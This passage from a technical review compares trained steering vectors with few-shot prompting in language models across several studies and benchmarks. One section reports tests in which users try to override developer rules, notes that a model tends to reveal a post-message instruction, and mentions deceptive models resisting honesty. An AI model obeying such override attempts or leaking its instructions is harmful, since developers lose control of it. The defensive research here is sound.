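Vectors trained on different examples also pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was very low. This follows from the counting argument for ten pairs, because even more vectors fit a single example, and two vectors from such a large space will usually be almost at right angles. In one setting, moving gradually from one trained vector to another did not raise the loss along the way, which is consistent with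 a large connected region of solutions.

The random seed can also cause low similarity. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports appreciably low similarity between vectors for the same task when only the seed changed between training runs. Yang and colleagues, however, trained five vectors for each of their seven tasks and found clear similarity within tasks, although it was only moderate in Llama3.1-8B. A vector's direction is therefore a poor guide to what it does, and its effect on new inputs is a better test.

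### When a model takes back a false statement

Dunefsky and Cohan also used one-example training to study how an instruction-tuned model recovers from an error. They asked Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, what Albert Einstein was best known for, and started its answer by writing that he was best known as a musician. The model typically continued with "Just kidding!" and then correctly described him as a physicist.

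Vectors trained to suppress this retraction removed phrases such as "Just kidding!" from all the answers, but the model still switched to correct information without warning instead of continuing the false story.

This could mean that the vectors had failed, or that an unannounced correction is more natural for the model than a consistent falsehood. To measure how natural an answer is, Dunefsky and Cohan gave the corresponding base model a series of ordinary accurate answers, followed by the answer in question, and computed its average surprisal per token:

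$$s = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the series of accurate answers and $T$ is the number of tokens. Consistently false answers had by far the highest surprisal. Answers that switched from false to true without comment had surprisal much closer to that of ordinary answers. Some trained vectors produced answers with even lower surprisal than the ones that switched. Dunefsky and Cohan concluded that the model's ability to recover doesn't depend on saying that the earlier statement was false.

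The disappearance of the phrases supports that conclusion better than the surprisal does. After a series of accurate answers, a base model will assign a higher probability to further accurate answers, so false ones would have high surprisal anyway. The experiment also illustrates a risk in training vectors. The loss applies only to the target text, so suppressing a phrase can leave the behaviour behind it intact, just as promoting "cold" after "hot" may not teach the model to produce opposites.

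A model can also learn much less from training on a single text than from having it in its prompt. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) asked Llama 3.2 1B questions about short passages. It answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in its prompt and 47.3% after one step of fine-tuning on the passage. The fine-tuning taught the model facts by changing its weights, so this is only indirect evidence about task vectors, but it is a reason not to assume that a model learns more from each example through training than through prompting.

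### Labelled examples in each study

The table gives the number of labelled examples for one task. The last column gives the number of examples in the few-shot prompt used for comparison.

| Study and task | Building or training the vector | Validation and choice of settings | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues, antonyms | up to 1,100 | 25 shuffled prompts per task, to choose heads | 10 |
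| Nguyen and colleagues, antonyms | 10 | unclear | 10 |
| Yang and colleagues, antonyms | 240 | 160 | 8 |
| Yang and colleagues, SST-2 | 872, including validation | included in the 872 | 8 |
| Dunefsky and Cohan | 1 | a handful in one experiment | none |

Only Nguyen and colleagues intended to give the vector and the prompt equal amounts of data, and their ten-shot prompt apparently malfunctioned.

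Some methods need more than one kind of label, which makes their training examples harder to count. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, trained on ten written answers per task and matched or beat LoRA trained on the same ten. But their method first extracts a direction from other prompts, 200 for most tasks, each labelled for whether it contains the wanted concept. They rightly note that such a label takes much less work to produce than a written answer, though it is still information that LoRA didn't have. They did not compare their method with few-shot prompting.

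### Why a learning curve is missing

For antonyms, Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of a vector with 400 labelled examples and of a prompt with 8, counting every example used for training, validation and choosing settings. This gives one point on each method's learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labelled examples. The two points can't show which method is better with 8 examples, with 400 or with any number in between.

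Prompting could easily work better with ten examples and the vector with 400. Someone with thirty examples would then need to know at what number the vector overtakes the prompt. No published study seems to have measured both methods across a range of example counts using a single optimised vector, although several come close.

Prompts and trained vectors probably benefit differently from additional examples. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025), a model labelled parts of speech with 83.5% accuracy after one example in its prompt and 89.4% after 128, so most of the benefit came very early. Trained vectors seem to improve more steadily. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives results for vectors trained on 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 72 examples to bring a chosen concept into a model's answers, and the scores generally rose with each increase. With three examples, settings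 chosen for the full data did as well as settings retuned for the small set. That experiment did not include a few-shot prompt for comparison.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures sample efficiency as the share of a method's improvement with 144 labelled examples that remains when the method has only 6, 12, 36 or 72. This works for studying one method, but comparing a vector with a prompt requires the accuracies themselves, because a method that improves very little with 144 examples can score 100% by improving equally little with six. The smaller runs also use a steering strength chosen with the full data, so the six-example result depends on more than six labels.

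In models that process both images and text, researchers have varied the number of examples used to train the vector while keeping the number in the prompt fixed. *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (2025) introduced MimIC, which trains a vector for every attention head and adjusts its strength to each query. In the model Idefics-9b, MimIC needed about 200 training examples to outperform a prompt containing 32 examples. With 1,000 training examples, it scored 59.64% on a test of questions about images, compared with 56.18% for the prompt. An earlier method with one fixed vector per layer scored 53.71% with the same 1,000 examples, still below the prompt's score.

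The same experiments also tested a prompt built by searching a large pool of labelled examples. For each query, a program chose examples with similar images instead of random ones. This raised the prompt's score from 56.18% to 58.07% and cut MimIC's lead by more than half. Yang and colleagues could have built a similar baseline from their 400 antonym pairs.

### Matched examples with trained prefixes

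In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave prompting and training the same examples. They trained prefixes, which are artificial entries in the cache that attention heads read at every layer. Ordinary prefix tuning starts from entries unrelated to the examples. Their method starts from the entries that the model computes while processing the solved examples, so before any training it is equivalent to few-shot prompting. Gradient descent then improves these entries. When training on one example, the method hides that example's entries so that the model can't copy the answer from them.

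The table gives accuracy in per cent. NLP-LR is a set of 26 language tasks, MMLU covers academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Examples | Few-shot prompt | Ordinary prefix tuning | Prefix started from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP-LR, GPT-2 | 16 | 35.6 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2-3B | 16 | 41.2 | 39.9 | 43.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3-8B | 10 | 50.4 | 52.7 | 57.9 |

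Ordinary prefix tuning scored higher than the prompt twice and lower once. Its largest lead was with GPT-2, an old model that gained less than one point from examples in its prompt. Lu and colleagues also tested five newer models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, on BIG-Bench Hard. Ordinary prefix tuning scored 5 to 14 points below prompting on all five, while the prefix that started from the examples scored 3 to 6 points above it.

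Lu and colleagues then varied the number of examples from 4 to 16 on NLP-LR and from 16 to 64 on MMLU. The prefix that started from the examples outperformed both alternatives at every number. This is the closest existing measurement to the missing learning curve, but a prefix is much larger than a vector. In Llama 3-8B, a prefix of 32 entries has about 2.1 million adjustable numbers, 512 times as many as one vector. A vector might overfit less with ten examples, or it might be too small to hold what the prefix learned. It would be easy to adapt the design to test this by training a vector on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pairs and comparing it with a prompt containing the same pairs, with any validation pairs counted in those totals.

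In 2022, Haokun Liu and colleagues reported that training can beat prompting with the same few examples, in *Few-shot parameter-efficient fine-tuning is better and cheaper than in-context learning*. The paper introduced IA3, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues later compared with their vector. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models, and ordinary prefix tuning's losses to prompting on newer ones suggest that their result doesn't hold for every method that trains a small change to a model.

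Training and prompting can also be combined. According to *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), Gemma-2 9B averaged 52.8% on 23 reasoning tasks after fine-tuning on 30 examples per task. Combining fine-tuning with examples in the prompt raised the average to 68.8%. With 150 examples per task, the scores were 69.7% and 78.7%, so the combination helped more when there were fewer labelled examples.

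## Comparisons with prompting on instruction-tuned models

In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja compared a single optimised vector with a prompt on Gemini 1.5, a chat model that Google released in 2024. They either trained the vector on 256 solved questions or put all 256 in the prompt. The vector did clearly better than the prompt on the first version of the model and slightly worse on the second.

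### The same 256 questions for vector and prompt

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of popular misconceptions. Turner and Kurzeja trained the vector with BiDPO, a loss that uses a wrong answer $y^-$ as well as the right answer $y^+$. It depends on how far the vector $v$ has moved the model towards the right answer and away from the wrong one:

$$\Delta(v) = \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x; v)}{p(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x; v)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

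The denominators are the probabilities from the unchanged model. At each training step the method picks a sign $d$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and computes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(d\,\beta\,\Delta(d\,v)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $d = +1$, the method adds the vector, and the loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. With $d = -1$, it subtracts the vector, and the loss falls as the wrong answer becomes more likely. So training looks for a direction that controls the choice in both senses. The subtraction turned out to matter little. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which leaves it out, worked about as well, and Turner and Kurzeja recommend it for its simplicity.

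The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for the vector and LoRA on version 1 are the model's unaided score plus the reported gains.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 1 | Gemini 1.5, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 74.6 | 75 |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8 | 95 |
| Vector | about 91 | 92.6 |
| LoRA | about 92 | at least 95 |
| Vector and LoRA together | 93.3 | no better than LoRA |

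The vector's gain rose slightly between the versions, from 16 points to 17.6. The prompt's gain rose from about 4 points to 20, overtaking the vector's.

The evidence that the vector did worse than many-shot prompting on version 2 is weaker than the evidence that it did better on version 1. The 2.4-point gap on version 2 amounts to about six of the 256 validation questions, which could easily be chance. The two figures may also come from different models. The baseline of 75% fits Flash, the smaller model, but the only curve that Turner and Kurzeja show for many-shot prompting is for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from about 83% without examples to over 95% with 256. However, they tuned the vector's settings thoroughly and report its accuracy on the validation questions, which favours the vector. We can conclude that the vector had lost its lead, but not that it had become clearly worse.

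This LoRA was a stronger baseline than those in Nguyen et al. and Yang et al. because it modified every layer. On version 1, adding the vector to it raised the score by 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7.

### One example, and a test with reversed labels

On version 1, a single training step on one question raised accuracy on the validation questions by more than 10 points. Several other random seeds gave gains of about 7 points. One question can't contain the answers to hundreds of others, so the gain must have come from better use of information already in the model. On version 2, training on one question gave no significant gain, while training LoRA on 16 questions gave a gain of 13 points.

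Turner and Kurzeja concluded in hindsight that version 1 was poor at learning from examples in its prompt. It had the knowledge to answer more questions correctly, and the vector elicited that knowledge where the examples did not. They think noticing this earlier would have saved them a lot of time.

They also measured how accuracy changes with the number of examples. The curve for the vector comes from version 1 and the full curve for prompting comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 2, so we can't tell from them where one method overtakes the other.

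Some of the early success came from a data error. The vector had seemed to improve scores on HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, in one case from 25% to 56%, but the labels turned out to be reversed. If every question had two possible answers, the true change was a fall from 75% to 44%. Turner and Kurzeja also came to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, because a vector might score well by learning simple patterns in the wording of the answers. The prompt's examples contain the same patterns, so this casts more doubt on what both methods learned than on which did better.

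Results outside multiple-choice tests changed in the same direction. On version 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged free-form answers from the model with the vector better than those without it in 56.6% of comparisons. On version 2, the vector made these answers slightly worse. The researchers confirmed this by rating pairs of answers without knowing which came from the model with the vector. A team inside Google strongly preferred the steered version 1 for its application, but strongly preferred a written instruction with version 2.

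Turner called the result "largely negative" and gave credit to Ryan Greenblatt, whose scepticism about steering had predicted it better.

### AxBench and the vector that scored 0.026

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of comparisons with prompting, though its task is less like producing antonyms. It tests whether different methods can make a chat model bring a given concept into its answers. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a recipe, the model should write a usable recipe that mentions the bridge.

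They built data for 500 concepts in each of four settings, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. Each concept has 144 training examples. In 72 of them, a larger model has answered an instruction in a way that includes the concept, and the other 72 are ordinary answers. For testing, a language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for how well it follows the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

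$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer that ignores the recipe scores zero, even if it is fluent and about the bridge. Steering methods also have an adjustable strength. Wu and colleagues chose the strength for each concept using five instructions, then scored the answers on five others.

Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894. LoRA scored 0.615, and ReFT-r1, a vector also trained to detect the concept, scored 0.543. A vector extracted by subtracting average activations scored 0.239. The plain optimised vector, trained to make the 72 answers that contained the concept more probable, scored lowest, at 0.026.

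That last score, 0.026, is as suspicious as the zeros for ten-shot prompting in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, though here the vector is the method that scored poorly. *AxBench* trained the vector at a fixed strength of 1. Later work used nearly the same loss but varied the strength during training and tuned the other settings. The score rose from 0.072 to 0.663 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, and from 0.024 to 0.788 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists these scores and attributes the early failure to the fixed strength. The 0.026 is therefore the result of a poor training procedure and should not be cited as the limit of optimised vectors.

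AxBench also gives the two methods different information. The vector is trained on 72 written answers, without a description of the concept. The prompt is an instruction that a language model writes from that description. AxBench therefore can't measure whether a vector or a prompt makes better use of the same examples.

AxBench tests control over the content and style of an answer, not word mappings such as antonyms or translation, so prompting's lead there is only indirect evidence about how the methods compare on those tasks.

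### Vectors trained on preferred answers

Preference training narrowed the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a loss called RePS and trained each vector on 72 pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. For an answer $y^c$ with the concept and an ordinary answer $y$, the main quantity is

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x; f v) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x; f v)$$

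Training aims to make this quantity large. Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, $f$ is a strength the method draws at random during training, and $\beta^+$ gives more weight to the concept-bearing answer when the unchanged model assigns it a low probability. A second term favours the ordinary answer when the method removes the vector's direction from the activations.

Unlike BiDPO, RePS doesn't compare these probabilities with those of the unchanged model. Wu and colleagues argue that this comparison keeps the model too close to its normal behaviour, where a programming answer would almost never mention a bridge. The table gives scores from 0 to 2 for a single vector under three losses.

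| Model and layer | Prompt | BiDPO | Plain loss | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | not tested | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | not tested | 1.228 | 1.269 |

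RePS beat the prompt only in the smallest model, and only at one of two layers. The results for Gemma 3 aren't directly comparable with the others, because they are based on fewer concepts and longer answers. BiDPO did very badly here but well on TruthfulQA, so a loss that works on one kind of task may not work on another. BiDPO may have done better on TruthfulQA because choosing a true answer over a false one requires a smaller change in the model's behaviour.

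Choosing which tokens receive the vector also helped. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trained vectors that act on only four tokens of the prompt, two at the start and two at the end, and never on generated text. With a preference loss, the vectors scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 against 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 against 1.075).

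However, the prompt interfered less with other abilities. On a short arithmetic test, Qwen2.5-32B got 97.0% right without steering, 93.4% with a steering prompt, 79.2% with the four-token vector and 6.9% with a vector at every token. On these longer inputs of about a thousand tokens, the prompt was also better at bringing in the concept while keeping the answer relevant and fluent, scoring 1.47 against 1.08 for the four-token vector.

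In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained an intervention to imitate the effect of a successful prompt on the activations, with a separate strength for every token. It compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on giving a model a persona, but prompting remained stronger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the IFEval result to the inability of a single direction to represent more complex instructions.

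In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) found that prompting worked best on AxBench but that their extracted vector did better on truthfulness. On the free-form version of TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-9B scored 79.5 with neither method, 71.9 with a prompt and 92.2 with the vector. The prompt was a weak baseline, since it lowered the score. It was a single short instruction without examples, whereas Xenos and colleagues tuned the vector's settings for each concept. Turner and Kurzeja's experience with 256 examples suggests that a better prompt was available, at least for models that learn well from examples.

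The vector saves too little computation to make up for its weaker results in these comparisons. Zhengxuan Wu, first author of AxBench and RePS, calculated in the post *On representation steering* (2025) that a 400-token steering prompt adds only about 0.24% to the computation for each new token when the context is 4,096 tokens long. Wu recommends always starting with a simple prompting baseline.

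### When a prompt is not enough

Vectors enforced the developer's rules better than prompts did when the user tried to override them. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 simple rules about what the model should leave out of its answers. The developer applied each rule either with a written instruction or with a trained vector in reverse, and the user then asked the model to break it.

| Way of enforcing the rule | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
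|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Without such an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than the vector in every model. The attack works against prompting because the model follows both the developer's text and the user's, whereas the user's text can't remove a vector. The attack also overrode the written rule more easily in the larger model. Wu and colleagues conclude that better instruction-following makes a model more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

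In another test, the prompt contained many question-and-answer pairs that broke the rule. With Gemma-3-12B, the vector did much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, and about as well as one placed after it. But the model is prone to reveal an instruction placed after the message.

Jacob Dunefsky, who trained the one-example vectors described in the previous section, made a related argument in response to the Gemini results. He accepts that vectors may not be very useful where an ordinary prompt works, but says the most important cases for safety are those where it doesn't. A deceptive model may not become honest when asked, whereas a vector changes the model's activations directly.

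The argument is reasonable, and the results on cancelled instructions support part of it, although none of those models was deceptive. The argument doesn't support using antonym vectors, because there is no reason to expect a model to resist a list of opposites.

### How a vector can stand in for a prompt token

A prompt and a vector can affect the model in similar ways, because later tokens read both through attention. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved a limited form of this equivalence. An attention head's output is the average of one vector $v_j$ per position, called a value, with weights $a_j$:

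$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

An extra prompt token $p$ adds $a_p v_p$ to the numerator and $a_p$ to the denominator. Changing the activation of an existing token $t$ has exactly the same effect if its weight and value become

$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

Token $t$ then makes its own contribution and that of the missing prompt token. The weight and the value come from the same activation, so the two conditions could conflict. But in Llama3-8B, a value has 128 numbers and an activation has 4,096, so many changes to the activation leave the value unchanged. Zhu and Zhu show that a suitable vector exists if at least one of these changes alters the weight.

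The proof covers one token attending to the prompt through one head in one layer. Another token will usually assign different attention weights, so it may need a different vector. Zhu and Zhu show that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance between the new token's query and the queries for which the match is exact. Matching several prompt tokens at once adds further conditions. In OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to rise with prompt length.

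A ten-shot antonym prompt has about forty tokens of examples, so one fixed vector is unlikely to reproduce its effect on attention very closely. But an optimised vector only has to produce the right answers, and it may do so in a different way from the prompt.

They added extracted vectors to Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, mostly at only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Steering at one token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer and did less damage to other abilities. Prompting worked well for changing sentiment and politeness and for getting the models to put a mathematical answer in a box. Steering worked better than prompting for getting them to refuse harmful requests and to give the answer in plain text. The models seem to box answers by default, which would make a boxed answer easier to prompt for than a plain one. This is weaker evidence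 for Dunefsky's view that vectors are most useful where prompting works poorly.

### Adding a vector to a prompt with examples

If examples already give the model most of what the vector would add, the vector should help less once the examples are in the prompt. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Want Better Synthetic Data?* by having four chat models write training texts in eleven languages, training small classifiers on them, and measuring how well the classifiers labelled real texts. One kind of vector pointed from machine-translated text towards human-written text. The table gives its average benefit at an early layer, in points of F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

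| Model | Added to a zero-shot prompt | Added to a few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.55 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.70 | 1.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.29 | 2.04 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.53 | 2.91 |

Adding examples to the prompt clearly reduced the vector's benefit in the two smaller models but hardly changed it in the larger ones. Cegin and colleagues suggest that the examples already move the model towards human-like text, so the vector adds less. That fits the results for the smaller models, but it doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-70B benefited slightly more from the vector with examples than without.

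All of these gains are somewhat inflated, because Cegin and colleagues used validation data to pick the best of four strengths for each language and task. When they used one strength for all languages, there were considerably fewer improvements.

The vectors here were extracted from texts other than the prompt's examples and carried different information. Yang and colleagues' optimised vectors improved performance when added to an eight-shot prompt, but they too carried different information, because they were trained on hundreds of other examples. Neither result shows that a vector trained on ten pairs would help when the prompt already contains those pairs.

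*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested 25 different numbers of in-context examples together with 29 steering strengths for each combination of model and task. In Llama-3.1-70B, examples and steering jointly determined how often the model gave answers that fitted a persona. Repeating the same grid with optimised antonym vectors would show how many examples make the vector redundant.

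### Does the advantage shrink as models improve?

The Gemini study suggests that vectors have a mixed record because they help when a model uses its prompt poorly, so their advantage disappears as models get better at using prompts. It is the best evidence for this explanation because the questions and method stayed the same between the two versions and mainly the prompt's performance changed. Lu and colleagues' results follow the same pattern, with ordinary prefix tuning beating prompting on GPT-2 but losing to it on five newer models.

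The AxBench results also partly fit this pattern. From Gemma-2-2B at layer 10 to Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the prompt's score rose by 0.377 and the RePS vector's by 0.136. But the gap between the two methods hardly changed between the two Gemma 3 models.

A vector slightly beat the prompt on Qwen2.5-32B, which seems to be a counterexample because the model is more than three times the size of Gemma-2-9B. The prompt scored no higher on Qwen than on the smaller Gemma model, so the result is less surprising if the outcome depends on how well a model uses the particular prompt, not on its size. The concepts also differed between the two models, so small differences in score mean little.

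Yang and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Their vector scored lower than the eight-shot prompt in two of the larger models, largely because it did worse there than in Llama3.1-8B. So a vector can fall behind prompting in a larger model even if prompting improves only a little.

The explanation therefore seems right but incomplete, and a model's size or release date is a poor substitute for measuring how much the prompt helps on a given task. Few-shot prompts already worked well for antonyms and translation into French in models from 2023, so a vector probably never had as much room to improve on prompting in these tasks as it did on TruthfulQA with the first version of Gemini 1.5.

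The chat models in these comparisons all date from 2024 or 2025: Gemini 1.5, Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. Gemma 3 is the newest model tested with an optimised vector, because the work on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 used extracted vectors. There seems to be no published comparison of an optimised vector with prompting on an open-weight model released in 2026.

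## Analyses of what the vector does inside the model

An optimised vector and a few-shot prompt can lead a model to the same answer through different computations. The training loss depends only on the answers, so it doesn't favour vectors that produce them the way the prompt does. If adding a vector makes the model answer "hot:" with "cold", this shows that the vector is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that the model uses anything like it when given a prompt with ten solved antonym pairs.

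Many different vectors can raise a model's accuracy on a task, but at most a few of them can match what the model computes by itself. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) split extracted vectors for four classification tasks into parts and searched for a better mixture. Adjusting two parts chosen for their expected roles often raised accuracy, but adjusting the vectors along random directions sometimes raised it substantially too.

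### What examples and instructions engage

Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot performance in larger models depends mainly on the kind of attention head that Todd and colleagues use to build function vectors, according to a summary in *When Context Sticks* (2026). Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples, and found that instructions engage partly different heads. They ranked the heads by Todd and colleagues' procedure, but replaced the shuffled examples with uninformative texts (random token sequences, natural passages and instructions for other tasks).

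The instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples share only four heads in the Llama models with eight billion parameters, and seven in two models with three billion. Two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance.

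Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, as one would expect if they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit comes from a larger change to the activations. In a more informative test, Davidson and colleagues made mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt (instructions or examples) and taking those heads' average outputs from the other kind. The mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones, but the drop in performance was mostly smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than the other way round.

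The results make it unlikely that all prompts for antonyms work through one mechanism, so an optimised vector could resemble the computation behind an instruction more than the one behind ten examples. A common representation of the task could still exist in a form that function vectors miss.

### How attention heads transform the vector

Yang and colleagues made the most detailed analysis of an optimised vector. They started from the output of a single attention head at the last token, token $N$:

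$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, W_O W_V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of token $j$, $c_j$ is the attention weight that the last token gives it, $W_V$ is the matrix that computes the head's values, and $W_O$ is the head's block of the output matrix. If someone adds a vector $\theta$ to the last token's activation, the head's output gains the term

$$c_N\, W_O W_V\, \theta$$

So each head adds its own transformed version of $\theta$ to the stream, scaled by how much the last token attends to itself. The residual stream carries $\theta$ onwards, so the same happens in every later layer. This is an approximation, because each layer normalises activations before the heads receive them, and $\theta$ can also change the attention weights.

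To test whether this is the main way the vector works, they added up the transformed versions over all heads from the insertion point onwards:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_{\text{later heads}} W_O W_V\, \theta$$

They then scaled $\hat\theta$ to the length of $\theta$ and added it at the middle layer in place of $\theta$. In Llama3.1-8B, this restored much of the original vector's accuracy gain. They also added $\theta$ to the final activation, since the residual stream would have carried it there, but omitting this step made practically no difference.

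The reconstruction worked in four of seven additional models: Llama3-8B, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B. It failed in Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-70B. The failures don't follow size or model family, since it failed in Llama3-70B but worked in Llama3-8B.

Even where it succeeded, the test is indirect. With the original vector, each head contributes at its own layer. In the reconstruction, the whole sum is added at the middle layer and then passes through all the later heads and feed-forward networks. Yang and colleagues also tried adding each layer's share at that layer, which is closer to the real computation, but this restored less accuracy. They attribute this to activations differing in size across layers, which makes the shares hard to scale. They may be right, but the successful version mainly shows that $\hat\theta$ is another working task vector.

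They also tested the feed-forward networks by giving each later one $\theta$ alone as its input, adding up the outputs and inserting the sum at the middle layer. This restored far less accuracy, so they concluded that the heads matter more. But a feed-forward network is nonlinear, so its output for $\theta$ alone can be very different from the change that $\theta$ causes when a query is present. In the two-word model used earlier to explain training, only the feed-forward units swap "hot" and "cold", yet they output zero when they receive the vector alone, so this test would wrongly suggest that they are irrelevant.

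*Small Vectors, Big Effects* finds a larger role for feed-forward networks. Its reasoning vectors were added just before the last layer. When they bypassed that layer's attention heads, they kept more than half of their accuracy gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 70% in an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model. These vectors acted on more than one token, so they may work differently from a vector for antonyms. Even so, given this result, it isn't safe to assume that trained vectors in general act mainly through attention.

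A vector added after the last layer of the Qwen model had a simpler effect, mostly making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no vector, improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

### Removing the most important heads

Yang and colleagues also asked which heads the model needs when the vector is present. They scored each head after the insertion point by multiplying the size of its output by the size of the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to that output. The score estimates how much the probability would change without the head. They then set the outputs of the top 10% of these heads (about fifty in Llama3.1-8B) to zero and compared the result with zeroing a random 10%.

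Removing the top heads reduced accuracy much more in all eight models. This result is more consistent than the reconstruction, but it was likely from the start because the scoring selects heads that affect the right answer. Some of these heads may carry information about the query instead of responding to the vector.

The attention patterns of these heads are better evidence that they respond to the vector. Random heads attended mostly to the first token, a common pattern in heads that contribute little. The top heads gave more weight to the last few tokens, where the vector was. In every model, the top heads were also most common in the layers just after the insertion point. Five of the eight models had a second group in layers near the end.

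Yang and colleagues measured these heads only with the vector present, so their results don't show whether few-shot prompting relies on them too. Removing the same heads while the model processes a few-shot prompt without the vector would test this. If accuracy fell as much as it does with the vector, both methods would depend on those heads.

### Turning the vector towards the answer words

The rest of their analysis follows the vector through the layers, using film reviews from SST-2. They applied the model's final matrix to activations from intermediate layers, which gives a rough idea of the word the model would produce if it stopped there. With a vector at layer 24 of 32, the activation pointed towards the two label words immediately, while with a vector at layer 8 this took several more layers. They also applied the final matrix to the vectors themselves, which gave task-related words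 for vectors at late layers and unrelated words for those at early layers. In Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, however, even vectors at late layers gave many unrelated Chinese tokens.

The vector's effect changed from slow to immediate between layers 18 and 20, which is also where activations in a few-shot run began to turn towards the label words. This suggests that the vector and the prompt use the late layers in a similar way. The general resemblance between the two runs is weaker evidence, because any method that produces the right label has to end with an activation that favours it.

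To explain the early vectors, Yang and colleagues asked whether all the later layers together act on the vector like one matrix $W$. If they do, the final activations with and without the vector differ by

$$h^L_{\text{with}} - h^L_{\text{without}} \approx W\theta$$

They fitted $W$ using many noisy copies of $\theta$, with noise half as long as the vector. With $\theta$ alone, the fit would have described only one direction. To test $W$, they used it to build a new vector. If $u$ is the output direction of a label word, the vector changes that word's score by

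$$u \cdot W\theta = (W^\top u)\cdot\theta$$

For a given length, the vector that most raises the combined score of both labels is a multiple of $W^\top(u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}})$. When this vector was scaled to the length of the original and added in its place, the model was about as accurate as with the original at most layers.

A matrix can be split into a stretch $\Sigma$ followed by a rotation $Q$, so that $W = Q\Sigma$. For example,

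$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

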